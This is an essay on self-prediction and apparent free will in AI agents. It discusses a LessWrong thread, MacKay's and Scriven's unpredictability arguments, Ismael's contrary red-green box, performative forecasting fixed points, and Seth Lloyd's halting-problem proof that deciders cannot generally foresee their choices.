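# Must an AI agent be built so that it cannot predict its own decisions? Self-prediction and apparent free will

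## The question and the terms it needs

Self-prediction is an agent's forecast of its own decision, reached without first making it. People usually do not know what they will decide until they have decided, and philosophers have often proposed this ignorance as the source of the feeling of free will. Self-prediction is a practical concern for artificial agents because a program, unlike a person, can hold a complete description of the procedure that produces its choices. If it could work out its decision in advance, it might lack whatever gives people the sense of having a choice, it might stop functioning as a decision-maker, or nothing might go wrong.

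The disagreement appears in an August 2010 discussion on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. The discussion followed JanetK's essay *Two straw men fighting*, which rejects both determinism and free will as tools for understanding decisions. In its example, Mary turns left at a junction for no particular reason and is badly injured when a car hits her at the next crossing. Afterwards she believes both that her turn had causes and that she could have gone right. JanetK argues that "being determined does not mean being predictable", and that even if physics fixes our decisions, we still have to go through the whole process of making them.

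One reader asked about an AI that knows its own source code, the text of the instructions that make up the program. JanetK thought it unlikely that an AI could foresee its decisions by examining the code without running it. Another commenter, Unknowns, argued that no AI can predict its decisions in detail before making them, because it has to run the code to learn the result. Unknowns concluded that an AI's decisions will seem undetermined to it, as ours do to us.

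A third participant answered with a few lines of code. The imagined AI's top-level decision function checks whether the AI is under water. If so, it returns the action "self-destruct"; otherwise, it calls a large, complex and partly random procedure. An AI that can read this code and does not rewrite itself knows, without running anything, that it will self-destruct if it falls into the water. It may still have no idea what the complex procedure would return on dry land.

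Unknowns replied that the AI would experience such an act as a reflex, not a decision. Unknowns compared the AI to a person who knows they will die if something crushes their brain, but does not decide to die. In the same way, the AI would only know what happens to it under water.

This reply is flawed because it would rule out every possible counterexample. The claim was that no AI can foresee its decisions. If someone describes an act that an AI can foresee, Unknowns can answer that it was not a decision because the AI could foresee it. This reduces the claim to the tautology that an agent does not foresee what it does not foresee. Unknowns more or less accepted that decisions are unforeseen by definition, using "decision" to mean a certain experience and holding that not knowing what one will do is essential to that experience. Others in the thread objected that decision theory, the mathematical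 study of choice, does not use the word that way.

Two substantive claims remain, though. The first is that whenever an agent works out what it will do, working it out feels like deciding. A commenter objected that they would sell their shoes for a million dollars, but that realising this does not feel like making a sale. Unknowns replied that at some lower price, perhaps $50 or $300, the commenter would be unsure, and would feel themselves deciding at the moment they knew their answer. The second claim is that the part of a program that makes intelligent decisions is never transparent to the program itself, though it may be to something more intelligent. When asked for a proof, Unknowns said that none was possible because nobody has a mathematical definition of intelligence.

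Both claims are worth testing because either could be false, but testing them requires a definition of "decision" that doesn't mention foresight. A suitable definition is the point at which a procedure for choosing among options settles on one. By that definition, the under-water program is a weaker example than it seemed, because the line that triggers self-destruction doesn't compare options. The program refutes the claim that an AI can't foresee any of its actions, but it leaves open whether an AI can foresee the result of weighing its options.

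There are three possible answers. The first is that an agent's ignorance of its own decisions arises without a designer's help. Finding out what a complicated procedure will return generally takes as much work as running it, so any agent with limited time and memory will fail to foresee its choices. JanetK and Unknowns both leaned toward this answer. The second is that a designer has to build the ignorance in. A capable agent with access to its own code might sometimes work out its choice too early, and the knowledge might then spoil the reasoning that should have produced the choice, unless some rule or barrier prevents this. The third is that the agent does not need the ignorance, and can choose well even when it knows, or is nearly sure, what it is going to do.

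These answers call for different evidence. A theorem covering every program of a certain kind would support the view that the ignorance arises without being built in. An agent that fails when it foresees its choice, and works again after a repair, would support building the ignorance in. An agent that foresees its choice and still works well would show that at least some agents don't need the ignorance. More than one answer may be right, since agents differ. The answers also have different consequences for the feeling of freedom. If an agent can choose without this ignorance and still feel free, the feeling must have some other source.

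### What counts as predicting one's own decision

The participants disagreed partly because they used the word "predict" for quite different feats. The program in question has its own source code, meaning that it can read the text of that code as data while it runs. Vladimir Slepnev, who posted a proof-searching agent in the same thread, described a simple version of this arrangement in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010). A function called world() calculates how well things turn out. To do so, it calls another function, agent(), which returns a number standing for an action. The agent() function can read the text of both functions, so there is, in Slepnev's words, "absolutely no uncertainty involved anywhere".

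An agent that can read its own source code has the information that determines its choices, but it may lack the time or the method to work out what it will choose. Similarly, the rules of chess determine the best first move, but someone who knows the rules still does not know which move that is.

"No AI can predict its own decisions" may mean that an AI can predict none of them, which a single foreseeable decision would refute. It may also mean that no AI can predict all of them. The under-water program doesn't contradict this second claim, since its author agreed that most non-trivial decisions would probably remain unpredictable. Much useful self-knowledge doesn't require predicting even one decision. One commenter described an AI that finds a slow routine for factoring numbers in its own code and replaces it with a faster one, without knowing what the routine would return for any given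 number.

A forecast can also be certain or probabilistic. Unknowns was speaking of exact, detailed prediction. The same commenter pointed out that a prediction does not have to be perfect to be useful, and people often make imperfect predictions about themselves, such as thinking it 90% likely that they will order the fish. An argument that rules out certain knowledge of one's own choice need not rule out such an estimate, though the estimate may cause its own difficulties.

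Commenters in the thread disagreed mainly about the method of prediction. A shortcut prediction determines a decision procedure's output with less work than running it. JanetK would have been "extremely surprised" if examining the code were faster or easier than running it, but for some programs it plainly is. A commenter wrote one that counts through two nested loops, each up to about the largest number that a standard type of integer can hold, and then "defects" (makes the uncooperative move in a game) if the counter is above two. In the programming language C, that largest number is at least 4.3 billion, so the count takes at least 18 billion billion steps. A reader can predict that the program will defect without running it, because 4.3 billion is more than two.

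Another participant wondered whether reading code is itself a way of running it in the head. In this case it is not, because the reader takes only a handful of steps. But the shortcut exists only because the loops do nothing of interest, and a procedure that weighs options may have no steps that can be skipped. The distinction between running a process and predicting it by a shortcut also resolves a side dispute. JanetK had written that predicting even one's own action of a moment ago would take more resources than the universe will ever contain. A commenter objected that a deterministic universe produces the action well within its own resources. That is true, but the universe does so by running. A predictor inside the universe has only a small part of those resources and would need a shortcut.

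*Superintelligence Can't Solve the Problem of Deciding What You'll Do*, a later essay from the same forum, raises the possibility that an AI could be better than you at working out what you will decide. It compares this to an optimizing compiler, which translates source code into faster machine code. The compiler can drop the nested loops altogether, though the meaning of the source code still determines what the machine code does. An outsider could have a similar shortcut for predicting a choice even if the chooser doesn't know what they will choose. This is why Unknowns could allow that a greater intelligence might understand a decision procedure that is opaque to its owner.

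Finally, it matters whether a prediction is revealed, meaning the agent learns it before acting, or sealed, meaning it stays hidden from the agent. An agent can react to a revealed prediction, so a machine built to do the opposite of any prediction it learns will falsify every revealed prediction about itself, though a sealed one can still come true. In self-prediction, the same agent predicts and chooses, so keeping the prediction sealed takes deliberate design. In the nested-loops program, the self-analysis routine that makes the prediction must also prove, among other things, that running it changes nothing that happens afterward.

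Unknowns also had an answer to the nested loops. It held that the AI experiences deciding when it analyses its code, and that the later act only carries the decision out. If asked when it decided, the AI would point to the analysis. The program's author replied that the AI would then be wrong. The definition of self-prediction resolves most of this disagreement. If the analysis goes through the same comparison of options as the choosing procedure, the agent has made its decision early and predicted nothing. If the analysis reaches the result by another route, the agent has predicted its decision, even if doing so feels like deciding.

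### Determinism, free will and the appearance of it

Determinism is the view that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens afterwards. Carl Hoefer's *Causal Determinism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes it from fatalism, which people often mistake for it. Fatalism is the view that certain events will happen no matter what anyone does. Determinism doesn't imply this, because what people do may be among the causes of those events.

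The other idea is predictability. Pierre-Simon Laplace, the French mathematician, imagined an intelligence that knows every force and position in nature and so can foresee the whole future. Hoefer writes that later mathematics showed no finite intelligence could have the computing power for this in a world like ours, and that even an infinite one could not if it were part of the world. Chaos, the growth of tiny initial differences into large ones, can make forecasts of even a small system fail. Conversely, parts of a world without determinism might be highly predictable. Hoefer concludes that determinism and predictability have no logical connection for finite agents inside the world.

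A bounded agent is a decision-maker with limited time, memory and information. Every person is one, and so is every program on a real computer. A program's determinism does not depend on physics in any interesting way, because code that uses no random numbers returns the same output for the same input.

Compatibilism is the view that free will can exist even if determinism is true, and incompatibilism denies this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) sets out two main arguments for incompatibilism. The first is that acting freely requires that one could have done otherwise, and under determinism nobody could, because the past and the laws of nature leave only one possible future. The second is that a free agent must be the ultimate source of the act, and under determinism nobody is, because conditions sufficient for everything a person does were in place before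 their birth. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, disputes this second requirement in *The Ultimate Source*. His example is a person outside a burning orphanage who agonises, "uncertain of what you will do", until the thought of a burning child overcomes the fear of fire. Under the requirement, this person still lacks free will if their past fully determined the outcome.

Compatibilists have rejected different steps of the argument. Some deny that freedom needs alternatives. Earlier ones tried to preserve alternatives by interpreting "she could have done otherwise" as "she would have done otherwise if she had wanted to", which can be true under determinism. The encyclopedia's entry gives the counterexample that refuted this interpretation. Danielle is psychologically incapable of wanting to touch a blond dog. Offered a blond puppy and a black one, she happily picks up the black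 one. She would have picked up the blond puppy if she had wanted to, so the interpretation implies that she could have, even though her psychology made it impossible.

Whether a chooser can foresee its choice bears on apparent free will, which is the sense, while deciding, that several options are open and that the choice settles which one happens. Yudkowsky, in *Dissolving the Question*, insists on separating this from the question of whether free will exists. Even if a philosopher proved that it does not, people would still think they have it, and something in their heads must produce that thought. A compatibilist and an incompatibilist could accept the same explanation of the thought and still disagree about freedom, so whether a chooser can foresee its choice does not decide between their positions.

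Ignorance seems to explain why an agent's options feel open better than it explains the agent's sense of settling which one happens. I do not know how a tossed coin will land, and both results seem open to me, but I have no sense that I settle which it will be. In *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, the computer scientist McCarthy (2002) did not start from ignorance. He traced the sensation to a mechanism that lists possible actions as though nothing had yet fixed the choice among them, and to the agent's ability to inspect that list. A programmer could build this, but participants in the 2010 thread disagreed about whether experience mattered to the question. Unknowns held that every intelligent being is conscious, while others saw no reason to bring experience into it. Even without knowing whether such a program would feel anything, one can check whether it treats several of its options as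 open while it chooses.

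## A machine that does the opposite of what it is told it will do

The philosopher Jenann Ismael's *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (2019) describes a box with two lights. It flashes red if it is told it will flash green, and green if it is told it will flash red. Any prediction given to the box is therefore wrong, even though nothing in the box is random. A simple deterministic program can do the same with the digits 0 and 1.

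Suppose a forecaster has the complete wiring diagram and must predict the box's next flash by typing "green" or "red" into it. The box flashes red if the forecaster types "green" and green if the forecaster types "red". Either forecast will be wrong no matter how it was calculated, so a faster computer or a better diagram would not help.

Now suppose the forecaster writes the forecast on a hidden card while a colleague types "red", which will make the box flash green. A forecaster who knows the wiring and what the colleague will type can write "green" and be right every time. A forecast revealed to the same box fails because it helps cause the flash, which the hidden card does not.

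A rule that makes an agent do the opposite of a prediction about it is a diagonal step. It works even if nobody announces the prediction, as long as the agent can run the forecaster itself. *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026) proves that, for any deterministic forecasting program with a known limit on its running time, one can construct an experiment that contradicts the program's prediction. The experiment runs the program on the experiment's own description and makes its first output bit the opposite of the program's first bit. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result about programs, guarantees that the experiment can contain its own description.

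Each experiment of this kind defeats one forecasting program, but another program may predict the outcome. A more abstract theorem in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) has the same limitation. Every device that draws conclusions about the world has some function that it cannot infer, though a second device may be able to infer it. If we count the two devices as one, the combined device also has some function that it cannot infer.

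### Forecasts that the agent would be right to believe

The idea predates the box. In 1950 the philosopher of science Karl Popper argued in *Indeterminism in Quantum Physics and in Classical Physics* that prediction has limits even in classical physics, because the predictor is itself a physical system. According to Takács, who has written on the same paradox, Popper derived the impossibility of self-prediction from the work of Kurt Gödel, the logician who proved that certain formal systems contain statements they can neither prove nor refute.

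Donald MacKay, who studied the brain, shifted attention from the predictor to the person whose choice it predicts. In his talk *Man as a Mechanism* (1960), which draws on his paper in *Mind* from the same year, he grants for the sake of argument that a super-scientist could examine your brain and calculate what is about to happen in it. Does the scientist then know the truth about your decision before you have made it?

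MacKay imagines a scientist writing a description of your brain and showing it to you. If it describes the part that controls your breathing, the excitement of reading it may change your breathing and make the description out of date. The scientist can allow for this by working out the effect and writing down a rate that will be correct once you have read it. MacKay thinks no such correction is possible for the part of the brain that takes in the description. Whatever the scientist writes, your believing it would change that part, so you would be wrong to believe it. The scientist can hold the description privately, but MacKay refuses to call it the truth, because you would also have to be able to accept a truth correctly. He calls this the logical indeterminacy of a free choice, meaning that there is no forecast of the choice that the agent would be correct to accept as inevitable.

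If this argument works, it applies beyond the box, because it doesn't require a contrary agent. We can test it on other kinds of agents. Suppose a forecaster tells Nora either that she will go to a party or that she will stay at home. She could react in four ways.

| Nora's way of reacting | Told she will go | Told she will stay | Forecasts that come true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes whatever she hears | goes | goes | "go" |
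| Stays whatever she hears | stays | stays | "stay" |
| Does what the forecast says | goes | stays | either |
| Does the opposite | stays | goes | neither |

A prediction is a fixed point if it remains true after the agent learns of it and reacts. Only the contrary Nora has no fixed point. If Nora does what the forecast says, perhaps because she was undecided until she heard it, then "you will go" is true and she is right to believe it. MacKay is therefore mistaken if he means that believing a forecast of one's own choice always makes it false. The scientist can use MacKay's method for breathing here too, by describing the state Nora will be in after reading the forecast rather than her state before reading it.

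His claim that the agent can't accept the forecast as *inevitable* holds up better. The Nora who follows forecasts would have stayed at home if the forecaster had said she would. The forecast "you will go" came true because she accepted it, and if she had rejected it and stayed at home, she would have been right. But the claim fails for the Nora who goes whatever she hears, because the forecast that she will go is true whether or not she believes it.

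MacKay could reply that he was discussing brains. A complete description of Nora's brain has to include whether she believes the description. If it describes her as believing it, it is true only if she does, and if it describes her as not believing it, it is false if she does. So no complete description can be true regardless of what she believes. This limit is real, but it applies to descriptions far more detailed than anyone needs to know whether Nora will be at the party.

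### A chooser who works out the forecast

In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), the philosopher Michael Scriven tried to show that some choices are unpredictable even when the predictor doesn't announce the prediction. He begins with an insurance agent who reveals what he expects, without stating it, by refusing to cover a driver against collisions. The driver may respond by taking more care. Scriven then considers a chooser who only suspects that someone has made a prediction. If the chooser knows what the predictor knows, the chooser can work out the prediction and do something else.

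Scriven calls such a chooser "contrapredictive", meaning that the chooser values surprising the predictor more than getting the best option instead of the worst. His proof also assumes that the chooser knows all the information the predictor is using and has time to draw the relevant conclusions from it. Suppose this information correctly implied that the chooser would take option A. The chooser would reach the same conclusion and take another option, which would make the conclusion false. The information must therefore imply either a false prediction or no prediction. Hiding the forecast on a card doesn't help, because the predictor has no justified forecast to write down.

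One objection is that the proof assumes that the chooser can do the opposite of what is predicted. Scriven answers with an experiment on himself. Someone announces a guess about whether he will turn his head left or right, and he turns the other way. Each guess has one chance in two of matching what an all-knowing psychologist would have predicted. After ten rounds, the chance that none of the guesses matched is less than one in a thousand, so he has almost certainly defied at least one prediction the psychologist would have made. This shows that he can defy announced predictions, but not that a chooser can always work out unannounced ones.

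Lewis and Richardson disputed this point in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966). The predictor has to take account of the chooser's calculations to foresee the choice, and the chooser has to duplicate the predictor's calculations to defy the prediction. For any given chooser, some predictor could do enough calculation to finish, and for any given predictor, some chooser could too, but it doesn't follow that both could finish against each other. If only the predictor finishes, the chooser never learns the prediction and it comes true, while if only the chooser finishes, the predictor can only guess.

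Scriven's proof requires that the predictor and the chooser both finish their calculations. Lewis and Richardson call this assumption the Compatibility Premise and see no reason to accept it. Giving the chooser unlimited time doesn't repair the proof, because the predictor could have unlimited time too, and then both might calculate forever. They also reject the idea that the predictor could succeed by making a prediction and then reversing it, because however many times the predictor reverses it, the chooser duplicates the final version and does the opposite.

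This reply defeats Scriven's claim that some choosers cannot be predicted by anyone. According to *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the predictor needs very little extra computing power. The paper compares the situation with a result in computational complexity theory, that a program taking n^2.0001 steps on an input of size n can simulate any program taking n² steps. A contrary Bob can therefore avoid being predicted by an Alice with the same computing power, but not by one who has slightly more and keeps her prediction to herself.

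The red and green box doesn't need to win this race, because the forecaster tells it the prediction and it only has to do the opposite. An agent that predicts its own decisions also has access to the forecast, unless a designer has blocked that access. If the agent is contrary, every self-prediction it finishes in time will be false, no matter how fast it calculates.

### What determinism promises a forecaster

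The box seems to conflict with determinism. If Laplace's all-calculating intelligence has to type its forecast into the box, determinism appears to guarantee that it can work out the right answer, but the box is wired to make whatever it types wrong. Ismael resolves the conflict by denying that determinism guarantees the intelligence can work out the answer. Determinism fixes the future only given the *total* state of the world, and no part of the world can have that information.

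In Newton's physics, a list of past events determines what happens next only if the list is complete. A body missing from the list could always change the result through its pull without breaking any law. To rule this out, the predictor would have to know that nothing else exists, which it can't establish by collecting more facts about particular places.

Relativity makes the point more precise, because no influence travels faster than light. To predict what the box will do one second from now, the predictor needs to know what is happening now everywhere within one light-second of the box, or about 300,000 kilometres. Information from the edge of that region takes the full second to arrive, and by then the box has flashed. In the talk *Laplace Meets Gödel*, Ismael (2024) extended the conclusion from classical mechanics to all physical theories, none of which allows a Laplacean predictor inside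 the world.

This removes the contradiction, but it doesn't explain why the forecasts about the box are wrong. Hardly anything 100,000 kilometres away affects a box on a table, so a forecaster could know everything about the box that matters in practice and still fail. Ismael attributes this failure to interference, which means that the known facts determine the flash only through the forecast itself. To calculate the flash, the forecaster must first know what it will type, which is what it is trying to calculate.

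Garrett and Joaquin (2021), in *Ismael on the Paradox of Predictability*, reply that the paradox can be resolved without denying that an all-knowing predictor could exist inside the world. Their example is a sentence in which a speaker correctly predicts that you will have eggs for breakfast and you, having heard this, choose not to have eggs. The sentence contradicts itself without mentioning determinism or perfect knowledge. They are right that logic alone rules out correctly telling a working contrary box what it will do. Ismael's argument from physics is about a different question, whether determinism by itself makes an all-knowing predictor possible, and it would matter even in a world without contrary boxes.

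Takács draws a much stronger conclusion, that scientific determinism contradicts itself. This is plausible if "scientific determinism" means what Popper meant by it, that a predictor within the world could foresee any event. But the box works deterministically from input to output, so it doesn't follow that some events lack sufficient causes. Scriven had already separated determinism from predictability. He took determinism to mean that we could explain a choice exactly after it happened, which can be true even if we couldn't predict it.

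### When an announced figure can come true

A forecaster facing the box has only two possible answers, whereas a forecast of a quantity can also take values in between. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the question of whether a published forecast can still be accurate to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that a published economic forecast changes the economy and so invalidates itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about elections, proved that a published forecast need not invalidate itself.

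In a simple example, a candidate would win 60% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, but she loses half a point to her rival for every point by which a published forecast puts her above 50%. If the pollster announces 60%, she gets 55%, and the forecast is wrong. If the pollster announces about 56.7%, she loses about 3.3 points and gets 56.7%. The pollster has found the fixed point by taking the voters' reaction into account, as MacKay's scientist did with breathing.

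The proof that such a figure exists assumes only that people's reactions are continuous, meaning that small changes in the announced figure never make the result jump. Let R(p) be the result when the pollster announces p, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. If the pollster announces 0, the result can't be lower than the forecast, so R(p) − p is zero or positive. If the pollster announces 1, the result can't be higher, so R(p) − p is zero or negative. Because R is continuous, R(p) − p must equal zero somewhere from 0 to 1, and there the announced figure and the result agree. Simon's version uses a drawing, in which a pencil line from the left side of a square to the right side must cross the diagonal unless the pencil is lifted off the paper.

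Scriven objected that voters do sometimes make the result jump. Suppose 55% of voters support a candidate, but some of them, making up 10% of all voters, will switch as soon as a forecast shows her winning. She gets 55% if the pollster announces 50% or less, and 45% if the pollster announces more than 50%. No announced figure is correct, so the electorate behaves like the red and green box. If only 3% of all voters would switch, a forecast of 52% would come true.

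Researchers disagree about how often real reactions are continuous. According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), the 1954 proofs have survived several challenges to their logic and mathematics, but some authors think continuity is so unrealistic that the result rarely applies. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster may never find a fixed point even when one exists, because Grunberg and Modigliani's model requires the forecaster to know the whole reaction function, including how far people will believe the forecast.

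A forecaster can predict the contrary box correctly by announcing a probability instead of a color, provided the box reacts smoothly to the announcement. For example, if the box flashes green with probability 1 − p when the announced probability of green is p, then one half is a fixed point, meaning that announcing it makes it correct. But if the box flashes green whenever the announced probability is below one half, and red otherwise, there is no fixed point.

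A forecaster can be right on average even against this second box. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a forecaster who randomises can always find forecasts that match outcomes on average, even if the reactions jump. Against the box, the forecaster could toss a coin to choose between announcing 49% and 51%. The box flashes green after every 49% and red after every 51%, so it flashes green half the time, matching the average forecast of 50%. But these forecasts are useless for telling one flash from another. The paper shows that, in general, forecasts can pass very demanding tests of this kind while explaining none of the variation in outcomes.

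A forecaster who knows a fixed point may still have a reason to announce something else. A proper scoring rule scores forecasts so that forecasters normally get the highest expected score by reporting their honest probability. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) contains a proof that when forecasts influence events, the forecast with the highest expected score is almost never a fixed point, under fairly mild assumptions.

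Suppose that announcing a probability p makes the true probability 0.05 + 0.9p, and that the penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The only fixed point, where the forecast equals the true probability, is 0.5, and the average penalty there is 0.25. Announcing a probability of 1 raises the true probability to 0.95 and cuts the average penalty to 0.05. That forecast is slightly too high, but the penalty is lower because the announcement makes the event easier to predict. A designer who rewards an agent for accurate self-predictions could create the same incentive, and the agent might change its behavior to be easier to predict.

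### The designer's part

The box is unpredictable only because its designer put an inverter between the input and the lights. Without the inverter, the same box makes every revealed forecast true. Ismael describes a question with this property. If a predictor is asked what answer is about to appear on its display, whatever it displays will be correct. She thinks deciding is similar. Others may find it hard to predict what you will decide, but you can't be wrong about it, because whatever you settle on is your decision. By the definition used here, this is deciding, not self-prediction, because the agent has no forecast until it has chosen.

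Ismael also thinks that we feel free because we can defy any prediction revealed to us, and that this explains the feeling better than the computational limits in Seth Lloyd's proof that a decider cannot in general foresee its decisions. Even if you could quickly simulate your own decision, you could look at the result and do the opposite. In *The Paradox of Predictability*, Ismael (2016) asks readers to imagine adopting this as a policy, and expects most of them to think that nothing could stop them.

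This explains well why a forecast doesn't feel binding when someone tells us about it. It explains apparent free will in general less convincingly, because people seldom hear a forecast before they choose, and their options seem open anyway. The box also does the opposite of every forecast it receives without comparing any options, so the ability to defy predictions doesn't by itself produce the sense of choosing among options.

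For an agent that has to plan, contrariness is usually a defect. The contrary Nora can't order a taxi to the party based on her own forecast that she will go, because making the forecast keeps her at home. A designer might still want a diagonal step for a special purpose, such as the chicken rule, which stops a proof-searching agent from proving too early that it will not take some action. An agent without such a rule can learn a true forecast of its choice whenever its reactions to forecasts have a fixed point. Even if the agent has the rule, anyone who can calculate its choice and keep the answer from it can still predict what it will do.

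## Seth Lloyd's proof that a decider cannot in general foresee its decisions

The red and green box defeats forecasts because its designer wired it to do so. Seth Lloyd, who studies quantum computing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks that ordinary decision-makers can't foresee their choices even without such wiring. In *A Turing test for free will* (2012), he sketches a proof of this and argues that not knowing our choices in advance gives us the impression that we have free will. If the proof applies to individual agents, a designer doesn't have to build this ignorance into them.

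Lloyd assumes that decision-makers, which he calls deciders, obey the laws of physics, and that a computer could in principle simulate those laws. He therefore treats a decider as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. He considers only yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a dog will flee. The argument also holds if the decider uses random numbers, so it doesn't depend on determinism. Lloyd presents the argument as a precise version of what MacKay and Popper had suggested.

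### The halting problem

A program that counts upwards from 1 until it reaches 10 will stop. If someone mistypes the 10 as −10, it will run forever. The halting problem is to find a single method that can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will stop. The mathematician Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no such method exists.

Suppose a program called Checker could always tell whether a given program would stop on a given input. We could then write another program, Contrary, which takes the text of any program and uses Checker to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. Contrary loops forever if Checker answers "stops", and stops if Checker answers "runs forever". When Contrary is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what Checker predicts, so Checker can't be right about every program.

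Lloyd gives every decider a number d and every decision problem a number k. A perfect forecaster would calculate a function f(d,k), which is 1 if decider d answers yes to problem k, 0 if it answers no, and F, for "fail", if it never answers. A program that calculated f would also solve the halting problem, because an output of F would show that the decider never stops. So no program can calculate f for every decider and problem. There is also no general way to find out in advance which decisions are predictable. Even a forecaster that may make mistakes must fail in some fraction of cases, though better forecasters can make that fraction smaller.

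Lloyd recognises that this result might matter little in practice, because it assumes deciders have unlimited time and memory, which real ones don't. If a decider has a deadline, a forecaster can run it until the deadline and see what it decides.

### Deciders with a deadline

Lloyd therefore gives each decider T steps to answer, where T depends on the lengths of the decider's description and the problem. If the decider has not answered after T steps, its answer counts as no. A program can now calculate f, but perhaps not within the deadline. To find out, Lloyd uses a method that *On the Computational Complexity of Algorithms* (Hartmanis and Stearns, 1965) introduced to show that computers can solve more problems if they have more time.

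We can write f(d,k) as an array with a row for each decider and a column for each problem. The top left corner might look like this:

| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Problem 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decider 1 | **1** | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Decider 2 | 0 | **0** | 1 | 1 |
| Decider 3 | 1 | 1 | **1** | 0 |
| Decider 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | **0** |

The bold diagonal contains each decider's answer to the problem that shares its number: 1, 0, 1, 0. Flipping every entry gives 0, 1, 0, 1. Lloyd calls the flipped sequence g, so g(k) = NOT f(k,k). No row can equal g, because row 1 differs from it in column 1, row 2 in column 2, and so on for every row.

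Suppose a forecaster could calculate every entry within the deadline. Then a decider could answer problem k by running the forecaster on the entry (k,k) and flipping the result. Flipping adds almost no work, so this decider would meet the deadline too, and its answers would be the sequence g. Since the array has a row for every decider, one row would have to equal g, which is impossible. The forecaster must therefore miss the deadline for at least one entry.

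The forecaster misses the flipping decider's answer to the problem numbered the same as that decider. If the forecast arrives before the deadline, the decider gives the opposite answer, making the forecast false. The forecaster can be right only if it finishes too late for the decider to use the result. In that case the decider gives no answer by the deadline, which counts as "no", and the forecaster eventually gives the correct answer, "no".

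The forecaster doesn't have to be very late. Hartmanis and Stearns showed that g can be calculated in about T² steps, and a year later Hennie and Stearns found a faster simulation method that takes only about T log T. For a decision that takes a million steps, ignoring constant factors, this reduces the forecaster's work from a trillion steps to about twenty million.

Lloyd applies the same diagonal argument to questions that universal deciders answer about their own decisions. A universal decider can simulate any decider from its description, including itself. Lloyd concludes that it is "less efficient to simulate yourself than it is simply to be yourself".

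### From "no general method" to "no decider can know"

The proof with a deadline shows that every general forecasting method is too slow for some decider on some problem. Lloyd concludes that a decider can't know her decision beforehand without effectively simulating the entire process that leads to it. This doesn't follow, because some quicker method may still predict a particular decision, even if that method fails on others.

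Lloyd accepts part of this objection, writing that you can predict what some deciders will do all the time, and what all deciders will do some of the time. But he claims that predicting our decisions takes, *on average*, at least as much computation as making them. The proof doesn't cover averages, since it only establishes that there is a worst case.

Suppose an agent goes left if the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 is even, and right if it is odd. It finds the sum by adding one number at a time. But the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to n is n(n+1)/2, so the agent could instead multiply 1,000,000 by 1,000,001 and halve the result. This gives 500,000,500,000, which is even, so the agent will go left. This shortcut lets the agent predict its own decision with a few arithmetic operations instead of about a million.

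Checking whether a number is even may not count as weighing options, so suppose instead that the agent has to choose between a single payment of $500,000,000,000 and a plan that pays $1 on the first day, $2 on the second, and so on for a million days. It wants the larger total, and its usual procedure is to add up the plan day by day. The formula n(n+1)/2 shows at once that the plan pays $500,000 more, so the agent will choose the plan. Whether we call this predicting or deciding early, the agent learns the outcome with far less work than its usual procedure takes.

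Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, describe an even more wasteful machine. Given 30 binary digits, it calculates roughly the billionth prime number, then stops without printing anything. They sketch a simulator that recognises this machine and infinitely many variants of it, and produces the same empty output without calculating the prime.

The proof sets no minimum on the computation needed to predict a single yes-or-no decision. Either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" will predict it correctly. The difficulty is knowing which program to trust, and experience is often enough for that. Lloyd recalls that at Josie's, a restaurant in Santa Fe, he used to study the menu feeling that anything was possible, and then always ordered the half plate of chile rellenos. His wife knew exactly what he would order. She presumably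 remembered his earlier orders and didn't need to simulate his brain. He could have remembered them too, so if he didn't foresee his order, it wasn't because predicting it took too much computation.

The halting problem does limit individual agents in one way. A universal decider can run any program, including ones like Contrary, so no method, including the decider's own self-analysis, can correctly answer every question about what that one decider will do. But this limit concerns the unlimited range of problems the decider could face, so it gives no reason to think the decider can't foresee a particular decision, such as what to have for lunch.

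Lloyd's claim that simulating yourself takes more computation than being yourself is true if "simulating" means running your own procedure step by step. The simulator has to keep a record of the simulated machine's state, look up the rule that applies and update the record, so each simulated step takes several real ones. Prediction doesn't have to work this way, as the sum shows. The number of steps in the original procedure also has limited significance, because Hartmanis and Stearns proved a speed-up theorem, by which a redesigned machine can do the same job in a half or a tenth of the time. The computer scientist Manuel Blum later proved that some functions have no fastest program, because every program for them has a faster alternative.

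A better argument that an agent won't foresee its own decisions is based on efficiency. An agent that discovered the formula for the sum would have good reason to use it for choosing as well as for predicting. The formula would then be its decision procedure and no longer a shortcut. An agent that keeps improving in this way tends to use up the shortcuts it can find, until it can learn what its procedures will produce only by running them. This makes ignorance likely for difficult new choices, but not for familiar ones, where memory helps. The agent may still be able to make rough forecasts, which can take much less computation than exact ones.

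### The four-question test

Lloyd turns his conclusion into a test that deciders can give themselves:

1. Am I a decider?
2. Do I make my decisions using recursive reasoning, meaning any process that a computer could in principle simulate?
3. Can I build and run at least a partial model of how I and other deciders behave?
4. Can I predict my own decisions beforehand?

A decider that answers yes to the first three questions and no to the fourth is likely to believe that it has free will. According to Lloyd, one that answers yes to all four is lying.

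A thermostat is a decider, because it takes in the temperature and decides whether to turn on the furnace. Lloyd thinks it would hardly regard itself as free, since it has only two internal states, "too cold" and "OK", and can't model itself. But the thermostat also can't predict its own decisions. So even on Lloyd's account, being unable to predict its decisions isn't enough to make a decider believe it has free will. It must also be able to model itself.

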